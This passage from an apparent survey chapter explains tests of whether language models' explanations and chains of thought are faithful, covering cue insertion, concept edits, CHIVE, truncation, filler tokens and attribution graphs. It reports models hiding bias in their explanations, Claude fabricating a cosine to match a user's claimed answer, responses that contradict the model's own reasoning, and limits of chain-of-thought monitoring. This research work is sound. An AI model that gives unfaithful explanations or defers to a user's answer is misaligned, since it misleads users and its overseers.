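= (10 × 54 − 30 × 6) / √(40 × 60 × 16 × 84) ≈ 0.20.

Phi is 1 if the explanations mention the cue exactly when it changed the answer, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to whether it did. In this example, the explanations mention the cue in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer and 10 percent of those where it didn't. A mention is therefore some evidence that the cue changed the answer, but an omission is poor evidence that it didn't, because the cue changed the answer in 30 of the 84 cases where the explanation doesn't mention it.

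*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) introduced phi, a measure of faithfulness. It simplifies an earlier test from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which correlates whether an explanation mentions the changed input with how much the change shifts the model's probabilities. Phi needs only the answers and explanations, so it also works for models whose developers don't reveal probabilities.

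Siegel and colleagues inserted single adjectives and adverbs as cues. One model's input described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. The model assigned a 99.8 percent probability to the answer that this didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", it assigned a 93.8 percent probability to his being outdoors, and its explanation cited only the sweeping. Across 75 models, the larger and more capable ones generally scored higher.

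Phi also depends on how often the cue changes the answer. Suppose the explanations still mention the cue 25 and 10 percent of the time, but the cue changes only 20 answers in 1,000. Phi then falls from 0.20 to 0.07, although the explanations are just as informative as before. Effects this rare do occur in practice. On one dataset, only 1.4 percent of the inserted words changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. A tester should therefore report both mention rates along with phi.

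### Causes already in the question

Real questions rarely include a professor's opinion, so it is also useful to test causes that the question already contains. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

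To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then collected 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept is the average, over its alternative values, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D* = Σ *P*′(*y*) log [*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)],

where *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) its probability after the edit. The divergence is 0 if the edit changes nothing. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 log (0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log (0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms.

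The faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite that concept. It extends the idea behind phi from yes-or-no variables to degrees of influence and rates of mention. The table shows some of the largest mismatches.

| Model and question | Concept | Effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which of two volunteers is incompetent | Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
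| | The tasks they were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how to treat a patient who collapsed | Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| | Her refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| | Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

In the first question, a rich man was checking the oven at a bake sale and a low-income man was asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose between them and said the evidence was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, even though the men's described behavior was the same. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identities. The explanation misdescribes what led the model to decline, although declining may well be the right decision.

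On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. The 90 percent interval for GPT-3.5 on the bias questions, for example, ran from 0.42 to 1.00. A high score also doesn't rule out a serious problem, since GPT-3.5's explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's.

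### Finding causes that nobody suspected

Matton and colleagues start with a question and test each concept in it, while Karvonen and colleagues' system, CHIVE, starts with an unexpected behavior and looks for its cause. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find out what causes it. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the resulting explanation.

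The randomNum example, in which neutral parameter names nearly eliminated Gemma-3-27B's error, came from CHIVE. That edit alone doesn't show which feature of the names mattered, or whether something else contributed. Further edits helped to narrow this down:

| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Remove the surrounding program | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
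| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename the parameters "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |

Names that suggest upper and lower limits cause most of the errors, and the two names together cause far more than either does alone. Under CHIVE's labeling rule, the claim that renaming "min" matters is true because the error rate fell by at least 50 points, while the claim that the comment matters is false because the rate fell by less than 15. Asking for bugs lowered the rate by an amount between those thresholds, so CHIVE would leave that claim out. Although asking halved the error rate, CHIVE's written report presents the result as refuting the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug. Such reports can be less accurate than the measurements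 behind them, and Karvonen and colleagues use only the measurements as labels for evaluation.

They used these labels to test whether three tools that read a model's activations help a predictor judge which edits matter. One tool answers questions about activations, one describes them in words, and one breaks them into labeled features. The researchers scored each predictor by the chance that it rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. On Gemma's behavior, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with only the conversation and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the verbal descriptions.

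The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. Of 479 claims about edits that mattered, the verbal descriptions stated the causal link for only three. The descriptions could also suggest a wrong cause. Gemma once filled in a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", which is the name of a famous streamer. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The experiment didn't cover methods that alter activations, because a predictor using them could come close to running the experiment itself.

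### Why self-explanations helped with records but not here

Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors the models' own explanations. Those from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, without special training, didn't help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. But Mayne and colleagues had found that Qwen 3 models' explanations removed about a third of prediction errors on personal records and moral dilemmas. The choice of models and predictors probably doesn't explain the difference, since the models are closely related and both studies included capable predictors.

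Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the tasks. Mayne and colleagues mostly used tidy records with a few obviously relevant facts, while CHIVE looks for strange behavior in open-ended conversations. This selection may matter a great deal. If models explain themselves with common-sense theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, their explanations should be right when the true cause is obvious. For example, high cholesterol is a sensible reason to predict heart disease, and it may well be the model's reason. CHIVE deliberately selects behavior that surprises a reader, so common sense is more likely to be wrong about it. Mayne and colleagues' weak results on edited questions about stereotypes also suggest that the gains depend on the task.

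The predictors also differed in bias. On the records, they expected too many answers to change, and a sensible argument for the original answer helped to correct this. CHIVE's claims are balanced between edits that matter and edits that don't. Claude Opus 4.8 was already about equally accurate on both when predicting Gemma's behavior, so it had no such bias to correct. Each CHIVE claim also names a possible cause, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

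The two results may conflict less than they seem. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model's own explanation raised accuracy by only about one percentage point more than another model's did. An advantage that small would mean about 15 more correct predictions on the 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B, which could easily go unnoticed. Running CHIVE's edits on ordinary answers would help show whether selecting strange behavior explains the difference between the results.

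### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on CHIVE's results. They gave each model one of its own responses and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. On new investigations, both models performed nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

The training also helped with planted cues, though it hadn't included any. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing the cue would change its answer, whether or not this was true. Afterwards, in the stories about people's behavior, it predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where the user's opinion had affected its answer and 9 percent of those where it hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B made the opposite mistake of missing the cue's influence. Before training, it identified none of the opinions that had affected its answer, and afterwards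 it identified only 11 percent.

Qwen3-8B, at least, didn't seem to need access to its own workings to learn to predict its own behavior. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same data and predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior just as well. Training the two Qwen models to write full explanations was less successful. Only the larger model became better at reporting when a cue had influenced it. The new explanations made specific, confident claims that were often wrong, so on CHIVE's own cases they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

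### Asking the model what would change its answer

The test can also run in reverse, with the model proposing a change that would flip its answer and the tester trying that change in a new session. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* did this with small artificial datasets that contained every possible input. The income dataset, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education. Because the researchers had the model's answer for all 1,920 combinations, they could find the smallest change that would have flipped each answer.

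They measured how far the model overshot by dividing the unnecessary change in each feature by that feature's range, then averaging over the features. Suppose a model changes a person's age from 30 to 46 when 38 would have been enough. The ages run from 17 to 96, so the overshoot is 8/79, or about 0.10. If the model doesn't overshoot on education, the average over the two features is about 0.05.

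When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but it overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time.

Asking for the smallest possible change made the models' changes less likely to flip the answer. On the income dataset, the share that did so fell from 97 to 36 percent across the seven models. No model found the smallest change more than 32 percent of the time on any dataset.

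Unstable answers don't explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 percent of its failed changes failed under every wording. Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't fully explain them either, since o3 was always right when it had to pick the closest of four cases. More likely, the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never checked whether a proposed change would alter its own decision, and it often wrote as if explaining a different system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent. Simulability seems to have held, at least for the income task, while approximability failed.

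On harder tasks, the reverse test can fail for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. In an example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Llama 70B had to rewrite a math problem so that the answer would become 25. It made a mistake in writing the new problem, whose correct answer was 22, and another in solving it in a new session, where it got 26. When the researchers simply asked for a rewrite, no model got the intended answer in more than 13 percent of its attempts at these math problems, compared with 42 to 99 percent on movie reviews. When they first asked which parts of the problem had led to the original answer, one model's rate on math rose from 0 to 74 percent, but no other model exceeded 10 percent.

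A practical solution is to collect several proposed changes and test each one. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that this produces changes that flip the answer. If each attempt had an independent 36 percent chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed about 96 percent of the time. More attempts may be needed in practice, because a model that misunderstands a case may repeat its mistake. A successful change is useful evidence about the decision rule, but that evidence comes from the testing and doesn't show that the model knew the rule.

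### Objections to these tests

**Capable models may ignore crude cues.** Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently on a standard set of exam questions, even when a cue pointed to it. When it did, the answer marked correct in the dataset was often wrong. A test that relies on wrong answers would therefore have few cases to use, and those would be unusual. Some recent models do follow cues, however. In Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B switched to the suggested answer in 44.6 percent of runs, more often than any other model. For stronger models, a tester can use questions without a clear right answer, as with the stories about people's behavior, or look for causes that occur naturally.

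An explanation can leave out a cause without saying anything false. Any short explanation omits minor causes, and Siegel and colleagues show that asking for shorter or longer explanations changes the scores. In one example from CHIVE, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as random choice would. Like the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings, the model gave a sensible reason for a choice that depended mainly on position.

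In the other case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, but its reasoning usually didn't discuss how to portray him. Replacing his name with a fictional one reduced this to 3 of 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson seems to have caused the portrayal. Its reasoning left out this cause, whereas its reasoning about the shows stated a false one. Either can mislead someone trying to predict the next answer.

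If an explanation omits the suspected cause, a tester can ask the model for more detail or ask directly whether the cause mattered. The direct question needs a control, because a model may say yes to any suggestion, as Qwen3-8B did before training. The answers are informative only if the model says yes more often when the cause mattered than when it didn't.

**Edits can create unnatural inputs.** If an edit makes a sentence strange, the strangeness itself may change the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that randomly inserted words can produce incoherent text even after filtering. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of their edits that sounded most natural, because many in the top 20 percent were still very unnatural. Having a language model rewrite the whole question usually gives more natural text, but it can accidentally change other things. Some causes are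 also hard to separate, and Matton and colleagues' method sometimes fails when two concepts are correlated.

CHIVE therefore describes each edit by its purpose, such as replacing an athlete with a musician, and has another agent redo it. About 90 percent of the claims held up under the second agent's edits. A tester without such a system can make the same change in two or three ways and add a control edit that is equally noticeable but shouldn't matter. If "greyish" changes an answer and "brownish" does too, the model may be reacting to any added adjective, in which case an explanation based on the color grey would be wrong.

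## Testing whether reasoning written before the answer produces it

A tester can change the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, instead of changing the question. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this chain of thought can affect the answer. If the answer depends on the written steps, they are part of how the model reached it. If the model would have given the same answer without them, a tester has to check the chain of thought like any other explanation. It may still be accurate, since the model could work out the answer internally and then write down the steps it used.

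### Cutting the text short or adding an error

The simplest test is to stop the model's reasoning partway and ask for its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged four sentences, and the researchers cut it off at every possible point, including before the first sentence.

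In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One question said that 30 percent of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. The model first multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent.

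The scores in the table are roughly the average share of cuts or errors that changed the answer.

| Questions | Cutting short | Adding an error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

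The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic problems, the reasoning changed many answers but barely raised accuracy, and on text completion it lowered accuracy.

If the answer stays the same after an error is added to the reasoning, the model may not have used that text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Even when the answer changes, it may not follow from the edited steps. In the TV example, 7.2 percent is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is, so the altered steps don't explain the model's choice.

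Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, dealt with both problems by inserting errors with predictable effects, such as a restatement of the answer options with the letters shifted by one. A model that relies on this text should shift its conclusion by one letter, while a model that notices the error should reject it and keep its conclusion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, six open models reached the conclusion that fit their reaction to the error in 46 to 58 percent of cases, averaged over several kinds of error. For QwQ-32B, presenting the shifted list as a second thought rather than an ordinary next step raised the rate from 40 to 69 percent.

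### Rewording the text or replacing it with filler

Even if the answer depends on the text, it may not depend on what the text means to a reader, because a model could in principle encode information in its choice of words or punctuation. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and then let the original model continue from the reworded text. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information.

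Another possibility is that the model benefits only from having more tokens to process. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, but that result no longer holds for all models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler such as a list of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent on fairly easy competition math problems that it had to answer without any reasoning. With newer models, a tester should therefore compare the reasoning with filler of the same length as well as with no text.

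### Finding the sentences that matter

Cutting the text short can also make the wrong sentence look responsible for the answer. Suppose an early sentence sets up a calculation that reaches the right answer twenty sentences later. A model that has to answer right after the early sentence will still get it wrong, so that sentence seems to have had no effect.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, solved this by letting the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations from just after a given sentence and 100 from just before it, so that the model could write a different sentence. They dropped continuations whose replacement sentence meant much the same as the original. The sentence's *counterfactual importance* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it, the measure that Matton and colleagues used for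 concepts in a question. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80 percent of continuations with the sentence and in 30 percent without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance is then 0.30 log (0.30/0.80) + 0.70 log (0.70/0.20), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms.

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits, while each of the other four digits takes four. The model first counted four bits for all five digits, which gives 20. Its thirteenth sentence, which started converting the number to decimal, sharply raised the chance that the model would end up with 19, although forcing an immediate answer at that point showed no such effect.

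The two methods also gave different results more generally. Calculations seemed to matter most when the researchers forced an immediate answer, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when the model was allowed to continue. This is perhaps because the calculations follow almost automatically once the model has a plan.

The method takes a lot of computation. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence means about 14,400 for a single answer. The study covered only 20 pieces of reasoning on ten math problems. A low score doesn't show that a sentence is irrelevant, because the model may reach the same result another way when the sentence is missing.

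With access to the network, a tester can instead block *attention*, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The sentence stays in the text, but later tokens can't draw on it directly. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for each later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from continuations in 19 of 20 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking measures direct effects, while continuations also include indirect ones. Blocking also puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training, which can itself change the answer.

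### Carries in Olmo's addition

Addition is a good test case because the correct intermediate steps are known. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The first (SFT) was trained on example answers, the second (DPO) was also trained on preferences between answers, and the final one was also rewarded for answers that a program could verify. Dalton had each checkpoint add numbers of two, four or six digits and tracked the carries.

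Simple classifiers called *probes* could partly predict the carries from the model's activations. Using activations from the end of the question, they correctly identified the carry into a column 71 percent of the time in the SFT checkpoint and 74 percent in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57 percent of the time.

To test whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to swap it between problems. For example, 2316 + 1427 = 3743 has a carry into the tens column, and 2311 + 1422 = 3733 doesn't. If swapping part of the activations removes the carry from the first problem and changes nothing else, the model should answer 3733. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the SFT checkpoint and 12.5 percent for the final one. Another method, which copied the activations for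 the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never produced it in 64 attempts. The carries may be spread over more of the network than these methods changed, or the model may not add column by column internally.

The written reasoning had a much clearer effect. Dalton gave each checkpoint reasoning written by itself or by another checkpoint. Text from the final checkpoint led to more correct answers than text from the other two, whichever checkpoint received it. But a second experiment, on 100 easier problems, also measured what happened without any text:

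| Reasoning supplied | SFT checkpoint's accuracy | Final checkpoint's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two-thirds of SFT text | 19% | 20% |
| First two-thirds of final checkpoint's text | 22% | 17% |
| All of SFT text | 89% | 91% |
| All of final checkpoint's text | 96% | 95% |

The first row shows that the model could add without writing out its reasoning. Reasoning cut off partway contains partial results, such as the sum of one column, which may lead the model to give the wrong number. Someone who compared only the partial and complete texts would wrongly conclude that the model needed its reasoning to add, so a tester who cuts reasoning short should always include the case with no reasoning.

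The reasoning text could also override the answer a model would have given without it. On ten problems, both checkpoints answered correctly without any text, but the SFT checkpoint's reasoning led to a wrong answer. Given this reasoning, the SFT checkpoint repeated all ten wrong answers, and the final checkpoint repeated seven. The experiment doesn't show whether the checkpoints recalculated from the written steps or copied a result already in the text.

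Dalton also blocked attention to particular statements. With the rest of the text held fixed, statements that applied a carry affected later predictions more in the DPO and final checkpoints than in the SFT checkpoint, while formatting and repetitions of the problem had little effect in any checkpoint. But when the model wrote its own continuation, blocking one carry statement did about as much damage as blocking a random one. The preceding statement often contained the same carry, as in "write 2, carry 1", so Dalton blocked both the statement that produced the carry and the one that used it.

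| Blocked passages | SFT accuracy | DPO accuracy | Final checkpoint's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Two random statements | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Both carry statements | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

Blocking both carry statements hurt every checkpoint more than blocking a random pair, but for the digit that the carry affected, the difference was statistically clear only in the final checkpoint. Other digits also changed, and some continuations never finished, so losing the carry can't fully explain the effect. The results also come from one small model and exclude problems where it never finished its original reasoning.

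### Why harder tasks depend more on writing

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which process each token through a fixed series of layers. A later layer can't send its result back to an earlier one, but the model can write the result as a token, which enters the first layer at the next step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues from this that a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point.

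Suppose a calculation needs 500 steps, each using the result of the one before, and the model can do at most 60 of them before writing something down. The model then needs at least nine stretches of internal computation, so it has to write down intermediate results at least eight times. Filler tokens don't remove this limit because they don't lengthen the chain of layers. They do let the model do more calculations in parallel, which may be how Opus 4.5 gained from them.

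Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation it could do without readable intermediate steps, and they calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly across open models in recent years. Both measures are upper limits, and a model's actual ability to compute without readable steps may be much lower. The limit could rise sharply if developers adopted designs that pass activations from one step to the next without turning them into words.

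If a model needs written reasoning only for tasks too long to do internally, its answers should depend more on that reasoning as tasks get harder. Lanham and colleagues found this on addition problems, where reasoning changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in larger reasoning models. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. Another model read the same partial reasoning and reported whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

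On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text gave it. The table shows the average difference between how fast the probes and the reader improved as the reasoning continued. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
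| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning indicated the answer about as early as the probes could detect it. The contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS. Forcing the models to answer early gave a similar pattern. This second test matters because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as the carry experiments suggest. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU but only 30 percent on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

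The same reasoning suggests that more capable models should depend less on written reasoning for a given task. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight question sets. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other researchers found larger models generally more faithful. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, larger models also responded more consistently to inserted errors, and most models did better on the easier questions.

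These findings can be compatible because Lanham and colleagues' comparison measures whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, while Xiong and colleagues' test measures whether the model responds properly to text it has been given. Olmo could add without its written reasoning but still followed wrong reasoning when given it.

### Used steps and unmentioned causes

Even when a model uses every step it writes, other factors may affect its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes the same point about hard tasks, where a model must write out some of its reasoning but may leave out the rest. Suppose a lending model writes out an applicant's income and debts, calculates the ratio and compares it with a limit, but also applies a stricter limit in some postcodes without mentioning it. Changing the written ratio changes the decision, so the written steps matter, but a rejected applicant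 would still get an incomplete account. Planted cues often reveal such omissions.

A tester who suspects that the postcode affects the decision can give the model the same written reasoning with two different postcodes in the question, cutting the reasoning off before it states a limit or a decision. If the decisions differ, the postcode has an effect that doesn't pass through the supplied text. If they differ only when the model writes new reasoning for each postcode, the postcode affects the decision by changing what the model writes. For example, it might lead the model to mention a late payment for one applicant and leave it out for another. Each written step may then be a real cause of the decision, but the text doesn't show why the model included it.

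### When the final explanation departs from the reasoning

Reasoning models often write a long chain of thought and then a response that explains the answer more briefly. Users may see only the response. Tests on the chain of thought don't show that the explanation in the response is accurate.

The explanation a model writes after its reasoning can even change the answer. In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of the reasoning and had models answer either immediately or after their usual explanation. On GPQA, writing the explanation changed about 30 percent of answers for most models, but 16 percent for QwQ-32B and 51 percent for the smallest model. On one question about Tunisia, the reasoning concluded that the answer was B, 39 percent, and QwQ gave B when answering immediately. When it wrote an explanation first, it rejected 39 percent as inconsistent with the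 data and answered A, 24 percent. Such changes are probably less common when nobody has altered the conclusion, and they can improve the answer if the model goes back to sound reasoning earlier in the text.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, looked at cases where a cue or a change of setting had affected a model's answer. The response sometimes gave a different answer from the reasoning, in more than 30 percent of these cases for the smallest models. In other cases the answers matched but the reasons given for them differed. In one example, the reasoning included an admission that the result wasn't among the options and a guess that there was a typo, while the response confidently presented option A as following from the information provided. Sometimes neither text mentioned the cue that had changed the answer.

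Yang and colleagues also tested ways to shorten reasoning. When they asked Qwen3-8B to stay within a token limit, the share of its output devoted to reasoning fell from 78 to 33 percent, and it left out influential cues more often. They call such behavior "scheming", but a model that has to be brief will leave out many things. A tester could check whether mentions of influential and uninfluential cues fell by the same proportion. If they did, brevity alone could explain the omissions.

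## Comparing the stated steps with the computation inside the model

Most of the tests so far change what a model reads and record what it writes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure a model's consistency with itself rather than the faithfulness of its explanations. A model could use separate parts of its network to answer and to explain, and the two outputs might still agree.

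This objection applies to claims about the internal computation, such as the student's claim to have done long multiplication when they had used the carrying shortcut. Testing answers is still the right way to check claims about the decision rule.

### Comparing which words matter

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. The contributions are Shapley values. To calculate them, a program hides different combinations of input tokens and averages the effect of adding each token back. If φⱼ is the effect of token *j* on the probability of an output, its share of the total is

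*r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|.

An explanation consists of many tokens, so the program calculates these shares for each one and averages them. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer, *a*ⱼ, and those for the explanation, *e*ⱼ:

CC-SHAP = Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / √(Σ *a*ⱼ² × Σ *e*ⱼ²).

Suppose income, debts and postcode have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in a lending decision, but 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the explanation. The score is then 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. It would be 1 if the shares were the same, and can fall to −1 if they have opposite signs.

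The researchers tested 11 open models, all now old. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, average scores for explanations given after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Existing tests gave widely different results for the same models. Depending on the test, between 1 and 65 percent of LLaMA 2 7B's cases on this task counted as faithful. GPT-2's output hardly changed when its input did, so several tests gave it either 0 or 100 percent.

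CC-SHAP only partly answers the objection, and Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it too measures self-consistency. It shows which words matter but not what the model does with them, and it doesn't take into account what the explanation says. If a model adds 36 and 59, all four digits should matter both to the answer and to any account of the addition, so a true account of the steps and a false one could get the same score.

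### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model correctly answered 95. When asked how it got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found that the model had computed the answer differently.

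Two paths ran in parallel. One used approximate sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. The model seems to have memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100, such as 92, is enough to identify 95 rather than 85 or 105.

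The model's explanation is partly right, since one path does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but the researchers found no carry. The rough estimate makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8, as the carry does in the school method. The explanation fits the answer and describes the decision rule wherever the model adds correctly, but it is wrong about the internal computation.

The two methods might produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will be off by ten only when the sum requires a carry, but a bad estimate could make any answer off by ten.

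Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Training did not require the model's explanation to match how it adds.

In a second, more worrying example, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Claude's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, but the researchers found that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When they changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. Here the explanation is also wrong about the decision rule, so a tester could have caught the error without looking inside the model.

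### What attribution graphs show and leave out

The evidence for the two paths comes from an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how parts of a model contribute to one answer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for some of the model's components. The replacement is built from 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6.

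For a given prompt, a program builds a graph of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. It then removes the least important features, and researchers group and label the rest by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, reports that the smaller graph typically has a tenth of the original nodes and explains about 20 percent less of the model's behavior.

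A graph describes the replacement model, so its paths are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues changed the features in the original model and observed how the answer changed. Reversing the feature for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the tens digit and made the last digit that of 9 + 9. But reversing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The two paths do seem to be separate, but this simple account doesn't fully explain the last digit.

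The same last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In one test, Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 and predicted the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

Attribution graphs have three important gaps:

- They take the model's attention as given. Asked when World War II ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that B led to the answer "B", but not how the model recognized 1945 as correct.
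- The features don't capture everything. The graph includes the remainder as error terms, which nobody can interpret. For one garbled request to write malware, almost everything on the garbled words was error.
- They normally show only active features. Sometimes a model answers as it does because something has switched a feature off.

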